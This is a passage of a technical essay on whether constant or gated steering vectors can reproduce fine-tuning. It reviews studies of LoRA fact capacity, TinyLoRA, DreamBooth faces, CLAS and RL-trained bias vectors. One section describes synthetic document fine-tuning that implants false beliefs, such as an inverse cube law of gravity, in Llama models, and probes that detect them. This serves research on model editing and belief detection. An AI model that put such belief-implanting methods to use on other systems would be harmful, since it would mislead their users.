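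ΔW = v_1 k_1^T + v_2 k_2^T + … + v_N k_N^T.

When the prompt is about subject j, this adds

ΔWk_j = v_1(k_1·k_j) + v_2(k_2·k_j) + … + v_N(k_N·k_j).

If the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, k_j·k_j is 1 and every other dot product is 0, so the update adds exactly v_j. The fine-tune is then N gated vectors, each added for only one subject.

The constant share follows from this. The drift on a question about subject j is v_j. Suppose that all the values have the same length d and are perpendicular to one another. Their sum then has squared length Nd², by Pythagoras, and the average drift μ is that sum divided by N, so

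‖μ‖² = Nd²/N² = d²/N.

The average squared length of the drifts is d², so the constant share is 1/N. For 1,000 facts it is 0.1 percent.

This result assumes that the questions cover every subject equally often. If half of them were about one person, the share would be at least 0.25. It also assumes that the drifts have nothing in common, and real drifts probably do. All the answers in a telephone book are digits, for instance, so the fine-tune might push toward digits on every question. If every pair of equally long drifts has a cosine similarity of c, the constant share is

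1/N + (1 − 1/N)c.

With 1,000 facts and c = 0.5, that comes to about 0.5. Adding this constant part to the base model might well make it answer in digits, but it wouldn't give anyone's number.

Overlap between the keys matters too. If each pair of keys has a dot product of 0.1 instead of 0, a question about one person also adds a tenth of each of the other 999 values. Together those unwanted terms are about 3.2 times as long as the wanted one. Training can reduce the interference by building ΔW from rows that respond only to each subject's distinctive features, but a vector space can hold only as many exactly perpendicular keys as it has dimensions. Accuracy will therefore probably fall as the number of facts grows.

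A tiny constant share doesn't prove that no fixed vector would work. Meral and colleagues' fixed vectors improved the rendering of whatever words a prompt asked for, but those words were in the prompt. The telephone numbers are in neither the prompt nor the frozen weights, so the vector itself would have to contain all of them. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits, so a vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each could in principle hold almost 2,000 of them. But the frozen layers would also have to pick out the right number for each name, and they haven't been trained to read a vector that way.

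A single fact about a single codename is different because there is nothing to look up. With N = 1, the formula gives a constant share of 1. In Wang and colleagues' codename tasks, the vector only had to point to one thing the model had already learned, such as Tokyo, and the researchers supplied the gate. Two codenames for two cities would need two vectors and a rule for choosing between them.

### How many facts a LoRA can hold

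If each fact needs its own direction, an adapter with a higher rank should hold more facts. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* with two datasets. PhoneBook pairs invented names with invented telephone numbers, and an answer counts only if it matches the number exactly. CounterFact contains false statements about real things, such as that Paris is in Italy, which conflict with what the base model learned. The team trained LoRAs with ranks from 2 to 1,024 on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens. At perhaps 30 tokens per entry, the largest PhoneBook set would cover several hundred people.

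Recall improved with rank on both sets. At each rank, it stayed high up to a certain amount of material and then fell sharply, and lower ranks reached that point with less material. The lookup account broadly predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't mean that a rank-4 adapter holds four facts. The adapters covered many matrices in every layer, so even a low rank gave them many directions in total.

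Back and colleagues measured how efficiently adapters use their parameters. They divided the largest amount of material an adapter could hold before its accuracy fell below a threshold by its number of trainable parameters. This ratio was highest at low ranks, such as 4. So they split 64,000 tokens of PhoneBook among eight rank-4 adapters and trained one rank-32 adapter, which has as many parameters as the eight combined, on all of it. The eight small adapters kept high accuracy, while the single adapter was past its capacity.

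However, the experimenters always switched on the small adapter that contained the right entry, so part of the lookup took place outside the model. In a second benchmark, with questions about research papers, they chose the adapter by text similarity instead, and the split system could do worse than a single adapter. When they merged adapters, the answers got worse with each one added, from one up to five, even though they merged only adapters that the questions needed. Overlapping keys would produce this effect, since the terms written for one paper would also respond to questions about another.

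Where the adapter sits also affects how much it can store. On Llama, LoRAs in the first 16 layers generally stored more than those in the last 16, and LoRAs on the MLPs did better than those on attention in every setting tested. A test of whether a vector can store facts should therefore include early layers.

### The cost of a higher rank

Back and colleagues measured how many more parameters a higher rank requires, while Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, measured the abilities a model loses. They took map data for 14 small cities from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and replaced all the names with codes. They then trained Qwen3 4B for 100 passes on 1,938 questions and answers about facts such as which road is nearest to a given place. They tested it on 900 differently worded questions about the same facts. Before training, the model answered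 9.9 percent of these correctly, about the rate expected from guessing.

QLoRA is LoRA with the frozen weights stored at lower precision. The table shows each method at the checkpoint that came closest to 95 percent accuracy on the reworded questions, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the model's average score on five unrelated benchmarks (coding, instruction following, truthfulness, general knowledge and reasoning) as a percentage of the base model's score.

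| Method | Accuracy on reworded questions | Unrelated abilities kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.1% | 96.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 93.3% | 89.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 90.4% | 38.8% |

Raising the rank from 8 to 16 increased accuracy by 14 points and moderately lowered scores on the unrelated benchmarks. Raising it to 32 added about one more point of accuracy but lowered those scores a lot, and rank 64 was worse on both measures. The low precision doesn't seem to be responsible for the trend, since ordinary LoRA on the smaller Qwen3 1.7B also gained accuracy and lost benchmark performance as rank increased. At ranks 8, 16 and 32, its accuracy rose from 76 to 79 to 86 percent, while its average on the unrelated benchmarks fell from 57.0 to 52.0 to 40.2 percent.

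Rank alone does not explain the results in the table, because full fine-tuning has no limit on rank and learned the fewest facts. The training settings must also matter a good deal. Zheng and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for adapters of every rank, and one tenth of that rate for full fine-tuning. The higher-rank adapters ended up with larger weight changes, so some of the damage at rank 64 may come from steps that were too large for that rank.

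They also trained the model on 94,000 mathematics examples and found almost no difference between methods. Full fine-tuning and QLoRA at ranks 16 and 32 all scored between 42.0 and 42.6 percent on mathematics and lost about two points on the unrelated benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the trade-off is strongest when training has to add new associations and weaker when it reinforces something the model can already do. This is plausible and fits the lookup account, but gentler training could also explain part of the difference. The mathematics run used one pass over the data instead of 100, and its QLoRA learning rate was a twentieth of the one used for the map facts.

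A third study used far more facts. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, worked with 1.25 million training questions built from Wikidata5M, a large database of facts in the form of subject, relation and object. Their main subject is the hypernetwork, a second network that reads facts and generates the weights of a LoRA. They also examined the effect of LoRA rank, and the curve that fitted best was a power law plus a constant:

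loss = A·r^(−b) + C,

where r is the rank and A, b and C are fitted numbers. The loss measures how improbable the model finds the right answers. As r grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and C remains, so the gains from rank level off.

That constant may have little to do with storage. The evaluation questions rest on facts that never appeared in training, which presumably accounts for some of the remaining loss. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that rank-16 LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at almost identical rates as Dhankhar and colleagues moved to larger base models. A test of recall on the training facts might have shown a difference between the two methods.

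The three studies' results conflict at high ranks. Back and colleagues found that recall kept rising up to rank 1,024, though more and more slowly. Zheng and colleagues found no benefit beyond rank 32 and severe damage at rank 64. Training length probably explains some of the difference. Back and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps with eight examples each, or about 12,000 examples, whereas Zheng and colleagues' 100 passes come to about 194,000. The capacity tests also scored only recall, so an adapter that ruined the model's coding would still have scored well. I would give the PhoneBook results the most weight as evidence about storage, because the answers are arbitrary and the test covers exactly what the model was taught.

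### What fine-tuning teaches easily

Unlike the entries in a telephone book, a writing style can be produced by applying the same push to every response. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on both styles and new facts. They rewrote chatbot conversations in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and trained a separate model on each. Another model matched responses to their tones with 96.3 percent accuracy. To teach facts, they trained on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after the model's original training data ended. The fine-tuned models answered only 11 percent of questions about those articles correctly.

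The two experiments differ in several ways at once, so Zhao and colleagues trained nearly 700 models with LoRA to vary these factors separately. They changed the number of facts (20, 200 or 4,000), the kind of fact, the format of the training text, the kind of test, and whether the facts were about a real entity, an invented one or a persona for the model to adopt.

Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training data and the number of passes rose in proportion. This result bears most directly on the lookup account. Too little text per fact can't explain the drop, because each fact had about 10,000 characters of training text regardless of the total.

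Numbers were harder to teach than categories, such as which museum exhibited a fossil. Emotional facts were at least as easy to teach as categories. Wrong numbers were nearly always of the right order of magnitude. For example, one model was taught about a campaign with 578 donors and answered 912. A model could get this close without storing the particular number, either by learning what such numbers usually look like or by guessing from context. What many answers have in common may be much easier to learn than the details that distinguish them.

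Whether the facts were about the model's own persona made little difference. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning a character gives a vector while fine-tuning knowledge about the world gives something else. A model trained on twenty unrelated facts about a fictional park ranger has twenty separate facts to learn, even if it is playing the ranger. Zhao and colleagues go further and argue that there is no fundamental difference between customising a model and teaching it knowledge. Their results support this for the difficulty of training, but they didn't measure activations, so we don't know whether the resulting drifts have the same shape.

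The training format mattered a great deal. Training on questions and answers worked better than training on Wikipedia-style articles, even when the test was to fill in a gap in an article. Models also had trouble using a new fact as a step in a longer argument, even if they could state it when asked directly. So a low score after training on articles is poor evidence that an adapter lacks room for the facts, because it may store them in a form that the questions don't bring out.

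### Implanting a single belief

A model can repeat a statement without using it anywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how deeply a fine-tuned model holds an implanted fact. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and the target model trains on them. In most experiments, the researchers implanted one claim at a time into Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

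They measured depth in three ways:

- **Generality.** The model does a task to which the claim is relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. It also answers questions about consequences and makes rough numerical estimates that depend on the claim.
- **Robustness.** The model faces a warning that its training included something false, a request to find errors in a text that agrees with the claim, or four rounds of argument against another model.
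- **Internal representation.** A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, judges whether the model represents the claim like a true statement or like a false one.

The 24 false claims ranged from plausible events after the model's training data ended to "Gravity follows an inverse cube law". Most of the claims took hold by all these measures, but those that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. The base model's probability for the false answer before training predicted success well, explaining around 60 percent of the variation on most measures.

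For most claims, the probe classified the implanted statement as true and the correct statement as false. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so a constant drift at the probed layer would change both statements' scores by the same amount and couldn't reverse their order. If the same probe would have ranked the two statements correctly in the base model, the drift at that layer must depend on the statement. Adding a constant vector at an earlier layer could still cause the reversal, because the layers in between are nonlinear.

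In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to separate true from false across all topics. The probes detected most of the false claims, missing only the most plausible ones. But the probes may respond to quirks of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent use of words for surprise, so detection doesn't show that the model disbelieves a claim.

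Documents worked better when they were consistent with the invented world and stated its claims directly. Realism mattered much less, and replacing fictional experts and institutions with famous ones made no clear difference. Using a wider range of document types, while keeping the total at 40,000, barely changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on tests of consequences and estimates. Paraphrases of a single description were enough to teach the model a statement, but the training documents had to present it in many settings before the model applied it widely.

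Slocum and colleagues also tried AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly so that a given subject leads to a new answer, much like adding terms v_i k_i^T by hand. It often implanted one aspect of a claim but not the rest. So a model can return the new answer for a subject and still fall well short of what these tests count as belief.

A rank-1 LoRA was enough to implant one claim. It did much worse than the usual rank-64 LoRA after one pass over the documents, but its results were strong after ten. This suggests that gated vectors can store one claim and its supporting story, though constant vectors may not be able to.

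### The topic in the constant part

Training a model on facts does add a constant shift to its activations, and this shift reveals what the training was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues averaged the shift over the first few tokens of random text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Adding this average to the model's activations made it produce text that resembled the fine-tuning data in format and general content. Their test cases included models trained on synthetic documents about false facts.

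Slocum and colleagues saw a behavioural version of this. Without precautions, their models tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. They reduced this by adding the 40,000 web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a special tag that the model wasn't trained to predict.

The push arises because the training documents share a topic. If they are all about baking, raising the probability of baking words everywhere lowers the loss on every document, and no example penalises it. Ordinary web pages would penalise it. Minder and colleagues found that mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace, even at a ratio of 1:0.1 (one part pretraining text to ten parts fine-tuning data), and that adding enough largely removed it. Smaller training sets also seem to leave a weaker trace, which fits their suggestion that the trace is a form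 of overfitting.

Slocum and colleagues mixed in as much web text as synthetic text, ten times the lowest ratio that weakened the trace, and their models still held the implanted claims. If the claims had been stored mostly in the constant part, they should have weakened along with it. More likely, the constant part mostly encodes the subject, baking, and the part that depends on the input supplies the temperature when a question calls for it.

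When each model is trained on only one claim, though, the subject is hard to separate from the fact. If 40,000 documents all state that cakes bake at 450°F, a vector that makes the model write about baking may also make it output "450". A fair test would add the average drift to the base model and have it choose between 350 and 450, so that both answers are equally on topic. Training on many facts makes the separation easier, because the facts share a subject but have different answers.

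None of these studies fitted a single steering vector to a model trained on many facts, so the 1/N figure is a prediction from a simplified model, and the capacity results support it only indirectly. The Llama model with 40 implanted facts would be a good test. If its drifts were unrelated and equally large, questions spread evenly over the 40 facts would give a constant share of 2.5 percent. A much higher share would mean that the facts had a lot in common.

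## Can one vector teach a skill the base model lacks?

A model can have a skill and rarely use it, whereas a telephone number is either in its weights or not. It may solve a problem on one attempt in ten, or only when prompted to work step by step. Fine-tuning elicits a skill if it makes the model do reliably what it could already do sometimes, and builds a skill if the model couldn't do it at all. A fixed vector seems well suited to eliciting a skill, because the frozen network can already perform it. Building one looks harder, for the same reason that a fixed vector can't store a telephone book.

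### Telling the two apart

Arguing that the base model already had a skill because a vector brought it out is circular, so the evidence can't come from steering. One option is to sample the base model many times on the same problem. If it succeeds more often than chance, fine-tuning may only have made successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, the model may lack the skill, or it may need a different prompt.

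Invented material gives a cleaner test, because a base model can't already know a language or a face that someone made up after its training ended. The ideal experiment would teach one familiar skill and one invented skill by the same method, then fit constant vectors and a LoRA of equal size to both fine-tunes. If the vectors matched the LoRA on the familiar skill but did worse on the invented one, that would be good evidence that building a new skill requires a change that depends on the input.

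Meral and colleagues ran a test like the repeated-sampling test on their image generator. They ran the base model four times on each GenEval prompt, then scored each run only on the prompts that the model had failed in the other three. The base model succeeded on 14.9 percent of these prompts, the model tuned with reinforcement learning on 79.0 percent, and the base model with fixed vectors on about 77.5 percent. So fixed vectors can make rare successes common. But at a rate of 14.9 percent, the base model would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 80 percent of the time (if the rate were the same for every prompt), so the vectors are still eliciting a skill it already has.

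### Thirteen trained numbers

Very small fine-tunes offer another way to look for elicitation, because they can't add much new information to the model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, an adapter that can have as few as one trained parameter. An ordinary LoRA has far more, because even at rank 1 it trains a full row and a full column for each weight matrix.

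TinyLoRA takes its directions from the frozen matrix W. Any matrix can be split into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with a strength, and TinyLoRA keeps only the r strongest pairs. Write V for the kept input directions, U for the output directions and Σ for the strengths. The update is

ΔW = UΣ(v_1P_1 + … + v_uP_u)V^T,

where each P_i is a fixed random r by r matrix and training changes only the u numbers v_1 to v_u. The main experiments use r = 2. The adapter therefore measures the input along two directions, mixes the two measurements, and writes the results along two output directions. Several weight matrices can share the same trained numbers. Qwen2.5 7B has 196 matrices to adapt, so with 13 numbers in total, each number serves about 15 matrices.

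The researchers trained this model on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, using reinforcement learning with a reward for the exact answer. They report that accuracy rose from 76 percent to 91 percent with 13 trained numbers and to 95 percent with 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83 percent with 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. They tried seven learning rates and kept the best one at each size, so a poor learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

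The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper gives two baselines. Its benchmark table, which takes its baselines from an earlier study, lists the same untrained model at 88.2 percent on GSM8K. If that is the right comparison, reinforcement learning added about 3 points instead of 15, and supervised training made the model worse. A different prompt format or scoring method might explain the difference.

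The results on harder problems depend less on the GSM8K baseline. Morris and colleagues also trained on about 8,500 difficult problems and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 40.3 percent without training, 50.1 percent with 13 trained numbers, 53.2 percent with 196, and 55.2 percent with full fine-tuning. Training 13 numbers therefore achieved about two thirds of full fine-tuning's gain.

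The results depend heavily on the base model. On the smaller Qwen2.5 3B, training 16 numbers recovered only 29 percent of the gain from full training. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to perform equally well, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its main training. They also suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed the style of its answers, perhaps by making them longer. Both suggestions fit the idea that the fine-tune elicited a skill the model already had, though neither experiment tests the role of length separately.

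### What fits in 26 bytes

Morris and colleagues stored each of the 13 numbers in 16 bits, for a total of 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Since the random matrices P_i have nothing to do with mathematics, the trained numbers must hold nearly everything that training chose, and 208 bits can't contain a method for solving word problems from scratch. This is strong evidence that most of the skill was already in the base model. It doesn't show that the base model ever used the skill in that way, because an instruction that takes few bits to specify, such as "solve the problem, then write the answer backwards", can combine familiar abilities into a new one.

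They also explain the difference between the two training methods in terms of information. In supervised training, the model has to reproduce every token of a written solution, and nothing marks which tokens matter for getting the right answer, so it spends capacity on wording as well as method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes k attempts at a problem and receives a reward of 0 or 1 for each, so the rewards carry at most k bits per problem. Features that go with high reward accumulate over many samples, while irrelevant variation tends to cancel out.

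The number of bits in the training signal doesn't by itself explain why 13 numbers are enough. The GSM8K run made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass. That produced 90,000 rewards and up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times what the adapter can store. A supervised run doesn't have to store all of its data either, since it can ignore most of the detail and still learn something useful.

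A better version of the argument is that supervised training and reinforcement learning use scarce capacity differently. With only 208 bits, supervised training will learn whatever makes the written solutions most probable, which may be their phrasing or format, while reinforcement learning will learn whatever produces right answers. The experiment only partly supports this, because the supervised model also learned from the dataset's solutions while the other model learned from its own attempts. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently on the model's own outputs. Training on the model's own correct answers, with no reward, would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of unfamiliar text.

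### A small update need not be constant

TinyLoRA's update uses thirteen numbers, while a steering vector for Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 entries at a single layer. The two are simple in different ways, so the smaller count does not mean that TinyLoRA's update is simpler than a constant vector.

TinyLoRA adds a pair of gated vectors at each of the 196 matrices and takes their directions from the pretrained weights. Even in its smallest version, where all the matrices share one trained number, the update varies with the input. That version raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 4 points.

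The number of trained parameters limits how many different updates training can choose from, but not how much each update's effect varies with the input. So the 13-parameter result supports the claim that reinforcement learning elicits mathematical skill, but leaves open whether adding a constant vector could do the same. Finding out would require measuring the TinyLoRA model's drift and adding its average to the base model, or training constant vectors on the same reward, as other researchers have done for mathematics.

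### Six people the generator had never drawn

The best evidence on a skill the base model lacked comes from Meral and colleagues, who also fitted constant vectors to supervised fine-tunes of image generators. They began with four public LoRAs trained with DreamBooth, a method that teaches a generator a new subject from a few pictures and links it to an unusual word in the prompt. Constant vectors recovered 73 to 95 percent of the gain in similarity to the subject, while a LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors recovered 94 to 100 percent.

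A generator may have already learned something about a public subject, so the researchers invented six people. One image model drew a portrait of each person from a written description, and another redrew that person in nine more scenes. The researchers used the ten pictures of each person to train a LoRA on the generator FLUX.1-dev. They then fitted fixed vectors and an equal-sized LoRA to imitate the resulting DreamBooth model, with the same training samples and number of updates. They tested on 25 new prompts, using face-recognition software to compare the largest face in each image with the closest training picture. The table gives the share of the DreamBooth model's gain in similarity that each imitation achieved.

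| Fictional person | Fixed vectors | LoRA of equal size | LoRA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 82% | 14 points |
| 2 | 71% | 85% | 14 points |
| 3 | 73% | 81% | 8 points |
| 4 | 79% | 89% | 10 points |
| 5 | 83% | 91% | 8 points |
| 6 | 71% | 85% | 14 points |

The LoRA did better for all six people, by 8 to 14 points, and the 95 percent intervals never overlapped. By contrast, the equal-sized LoRA had shown no detectable advantage on the models tuned with reinforcement learning.

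Surprisingly, a constant vector recovers about three quarters of the gain for a person the generator had never drawn. This is partly because the measure gives partial credit. A face of the right age and sex, with similar hair and bone structure, will be closer to the target than a random face, even if it clearly belongs to someone else. A vector could therefore recover 75 percent of the gain without ever drawing the right person. In the sample images, the vectors produced a person's general look but a different identity. For a cat toy among the public subjects, they missed its painted face.

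The task also relied heavily on what the frozen generator, FLUX.1-dev, could already do. It could draw faces, and a new face may be largely a new combination of familiar features. These faces began as written descriptions and were redrawn by FLUX.1 Kontext, a model from the same family, so the pictures may have been unusually close to what FLUX.1-dev could already produce. Prompting the base model with each written description would be a useful comparison. If that recovered half of the gain in similarity, for example, much of what the vectors did would count as eliciting existing abilities.

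Each fine-tune also taught the model only one person's face, so the vector did not have to match faces to trigger words. A single vector for six people with six trigger words would have to do this, and if it encoded the average of the six faces instead, the result would probably resemble none of them.

At most part of the remaining shortfall is due to the vectors being constant. For person 1, the vectors missed 32 percent of the gain, but the equal-sized LoRA also missed 18 percent. Only the 14-point difference is evidence for input dependence, and some of it could arise because the LoRA acted in the attention layers and the vectors at the blocks' outputs. Training the vectors directly on the ten pictures might also close part of the gap, as training vectors directly on the reward did for the models tuned with reinforcement learning.

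Meral and colleagues conclude that supervised training on a new subject needs more than a constant shift. Their results support this for fine details of identity, but don't show that supervised training is the reason, because the supervised runs taught something new while the reinforcement learning runs improved something the models could already do. Supervised training on a familiar style would help separate the effect of the training method from the effect of novelty. Teaching a new face with reinforcement learning would be difficult, because the face can be rewarded only if the generator sometimes draws something like it.

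### Functions that steering can't express

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a vector to fall short of a weight change. Adila and colleagues prove that steering and fine-tuning can produce different functions, using a simplified version of one block. The block adds the output of an MLP to its own input x:

g(x) = x + W_2F(x).

Here F(x) stands for the MLP's internal features and W_2 for its last weight matrix. Fine-tuning W_2 changes the second term and leaves the first alone. Steering, in this proof, multiplies the whole output by a matrix I + H, where I is the identity matrix, so it depends on the input and is much more flexible than a constant vector. Doing both gives

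(I + H)(x + (W_2 + ΔW)F(x)).

The restrictions are easy to see when x is a single number. Let F(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and let W_2 be 1. The base function then has slope 1 for negative inputs and slope 2 for positive ones. Suppose the task is to compute the absolute value of x, which has slope −1 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones.

- Changing W_2 gives x + aF(x), whose slope for negative inputs is always 1, so it can't reach −1.
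- Linear steering gives b(x + F(x)), whose slope for positive inputs is always twice the other slope.
- A constant vector gives x + F(x) + s, which moves the graph up or down and leaves both slopes unchanged.
- Changing W_2 and steering linearly together can give −x + 2F(x), which is the absolute value.

The same method gives Ax + BF(x) for chosen matrices A and B, as long as A has an inverse, which almost all square matrices do. It sets I + H = A and ΔW = A⁻¹B − W_2. (The paper's proof has A − I in place of A in the second formula, which appears to be a slip.)

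The proposition holds F fixed, whereas full fine-tuning also changes the weights inside F. An MLP with two suitable units can reproduce x exactly, since F(x) − F(−x) = x, and fine-tuning could then adjust both terms. So the result doesn't identify a skill that fine-tuning can't learn. It is more informative about the constant vector, which can't change how this block's output responds to its input. Any new response has to come from later layers, where the shift may push existing nonlinear units into a different part of their range, so adding a constant can only bring out responses that the frozen network can already produce.

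Adila and colleagues tested whether the extra flexibility helps by training a LoRA and an input-dependent steering adapter at the same time. This worked poorly because the two tended to learn the same directions early on. The researchers then forced the steering adapter to write only in directions perpendicular to the LoRA's output. This version did better than simple joint training in seven of nine combinations of model and task, and tied in one.

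The evidence is weaker when the constrained version is compared with every alternative, including full fine-tuning and a larger LoRA. It had the highest accuracy in three of the nine combinations, tied for the highest in two and lost in four. Its wins were by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 points. Repeated runs in the paper's main experiments often vary by about that much, so these wins are at best weak evidence that the tasks needed the additional functions. Even if steering cannot produce a function in principle, the tested skills may not require it.

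### How much a gate adds

A gated vector is the smallest step beyond a constant, and Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, studied one whose direction they chose before training the gate. At each block, their method (CLAS) replaces the activation h with

h + (c·h + c_0)d.

The direction d comes from a classifier trained on up to 200 prompts with and without a concept. The method then freezes d and trains only the vector c and the number c_0, using ten prompts paired with the desired responses. If c is zero, it reduces to a fixed vector with strength c_0 at that block.

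The tests of CLAS covered 11 tasks, including step-by-step mathematics, translation, writing C++ instead of Python, and shifting a text toward positive sentiment. The prompts didn't mention the desired behaviour. The table gives average accuracy on ten of the tasks, leaving out one about overcoming refusals, where neither fine-tuning method succeeded. ReFT trains a small input-dependent change to activations, and both it and the LoRA have rank 1 here.

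| Model | Fixed strength | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5% | 58.3% | 62.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 86.3% | 78.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1% | 88.4% | 77.9% | 84.9% |

The benefit varied widely by task. Averaged over the four models, CLAS raised accuracy on mathematics from 42 to 76 percent and on translation from 43 to 65 percent. It made almost no difference to positive sentiment (86 and 87.5 percent) and did slightly worse than a fixed strength on pompous vocabulary. A translation presumably needs more steering at some tokens than at others, whereas a tone can apply equally to every token.

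These differences overstate what the gate contributed. The fixed-strength baseline used one strength for all blocks, chosen by trying several values and scoring the model's answers, while CLAS trained a separate strength for each block. A method with an adaptive gate but only one shared scale stayed within 2.6 points of the fixed baseline on every model when both used the same directions as CLAS. Training separate strengths may therefore account for much of the improvement. Setting c to zero and training each block's c_0 on the same ten examples would measure the gate's contribution more cleanly.

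Adila and colleagues' comparison is closer to that, because they trained their constant and gated vectors with the same loss. The gate changed average accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.2 points across models, while the gaps in the table above are 6 to 22 points. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Adila and colleagues also trained the directions and used much more data. A gate may matter more when the direction is already fixed.

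Gating explains little of CLAS's lead over LoRA on three of the four models, since a rank-1 LoRA is also a gated vector. The LoRA learned both its direction and its gate from ten examples, while CLAS took its direction from the larger set of labelled prompts. More training examples might well reduce or reverse the difference.

Ten examples are also far too few to teach a model French or C++, so all of these tasks elicit skills the models already have. Steering at a fixed strength scored only 43 percent on translation even though the models could translate, so its failure isn't evidence that the skill was missing. A vector may fail because the base model can't do the task, or because the task requires a different change to the activations at each token.

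Hsu and colleagues also replaced the chosen directions with random ones. Random directions scored 23 to 36 percent on average at a fixed strength, but 47 to 72 percent with a trained gate, and on six tasks the gated random directions rivalled the chosen ones. When the directions are random, everything specific to the task is in the gates, so someone who inspected only the directions would see nothing related to the behaviour, even though each one is a single vector at its block.

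## How much of reinforcement learning for reasoning can a vector reproduce?

Several experiments have trained constant vectors on mathematics with the same kind of reward as TinyLoRA. Training one vector per layer usually recovers most, and sometimes all, of the gain from training all the weights, while training a vector at only one layer recovers less.

RLVR gives each of the model's answers to a problem a reward of 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is that reward minus the average for the problem. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then moves the trainable numbers along

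average of a(x, y) ∇log π(y|x),

where a(x, y) is the advantage of answer y to problem x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y, and the gradient ∇ measures how that probability responds to each trainable number. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches nothing. The method therefore learns only from problems that the model sometimes solves, which favours eliciting skills over building them.

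To train steering vectors with reinforcement learning, researchers freeze the model's weights, add a vector s_ℓ to the residual stream after each layer ℓ, and start every vector at zero. Because s_ℓ is the same at every token, its gradient is the sum of the gradients at all the tokens. If adding some direction would help at one token and hurt equally at another, the two contributions cancel, whereas full fine-tuning can treat the two tokens differently.

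### One vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained four models this way on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They compared the vectors with full fine-tuning and rank-4 LoRAs, all trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy when the training and test problems came from the same dataset. The last column shows the vectors' recovered share, calculated from these scores.

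| Model | Dataset | Base | Full fine-tuning | Vectors | LoRA | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 116% |
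| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 92% |

An answer earned a reward only if it was correct and appeared inside a particular typesetting command that draws a box around it, so a model could solve a problem and still score zero. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.1 percent on GSM8K while the version trained to follow instructions scored 66 percent, so the base model's near-zero score probably reflects format more than arithmetic. Boxing the answer is the same task for every problem, so a constant steering vector is well suited to it. The results for Qwen2.5 Math and Llama Instruct are more informative because those models started well above zero.

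The vectors also transferred between datasets. When Sinii and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, the vectors beat full fine-tuning on three of the four models, by 1.9 to 7.9 points. The researchers suggest that training so few numbers guards against overfitting. When trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, the vectors did worse than full fine-tuning on three models, by up to 6.9 points.

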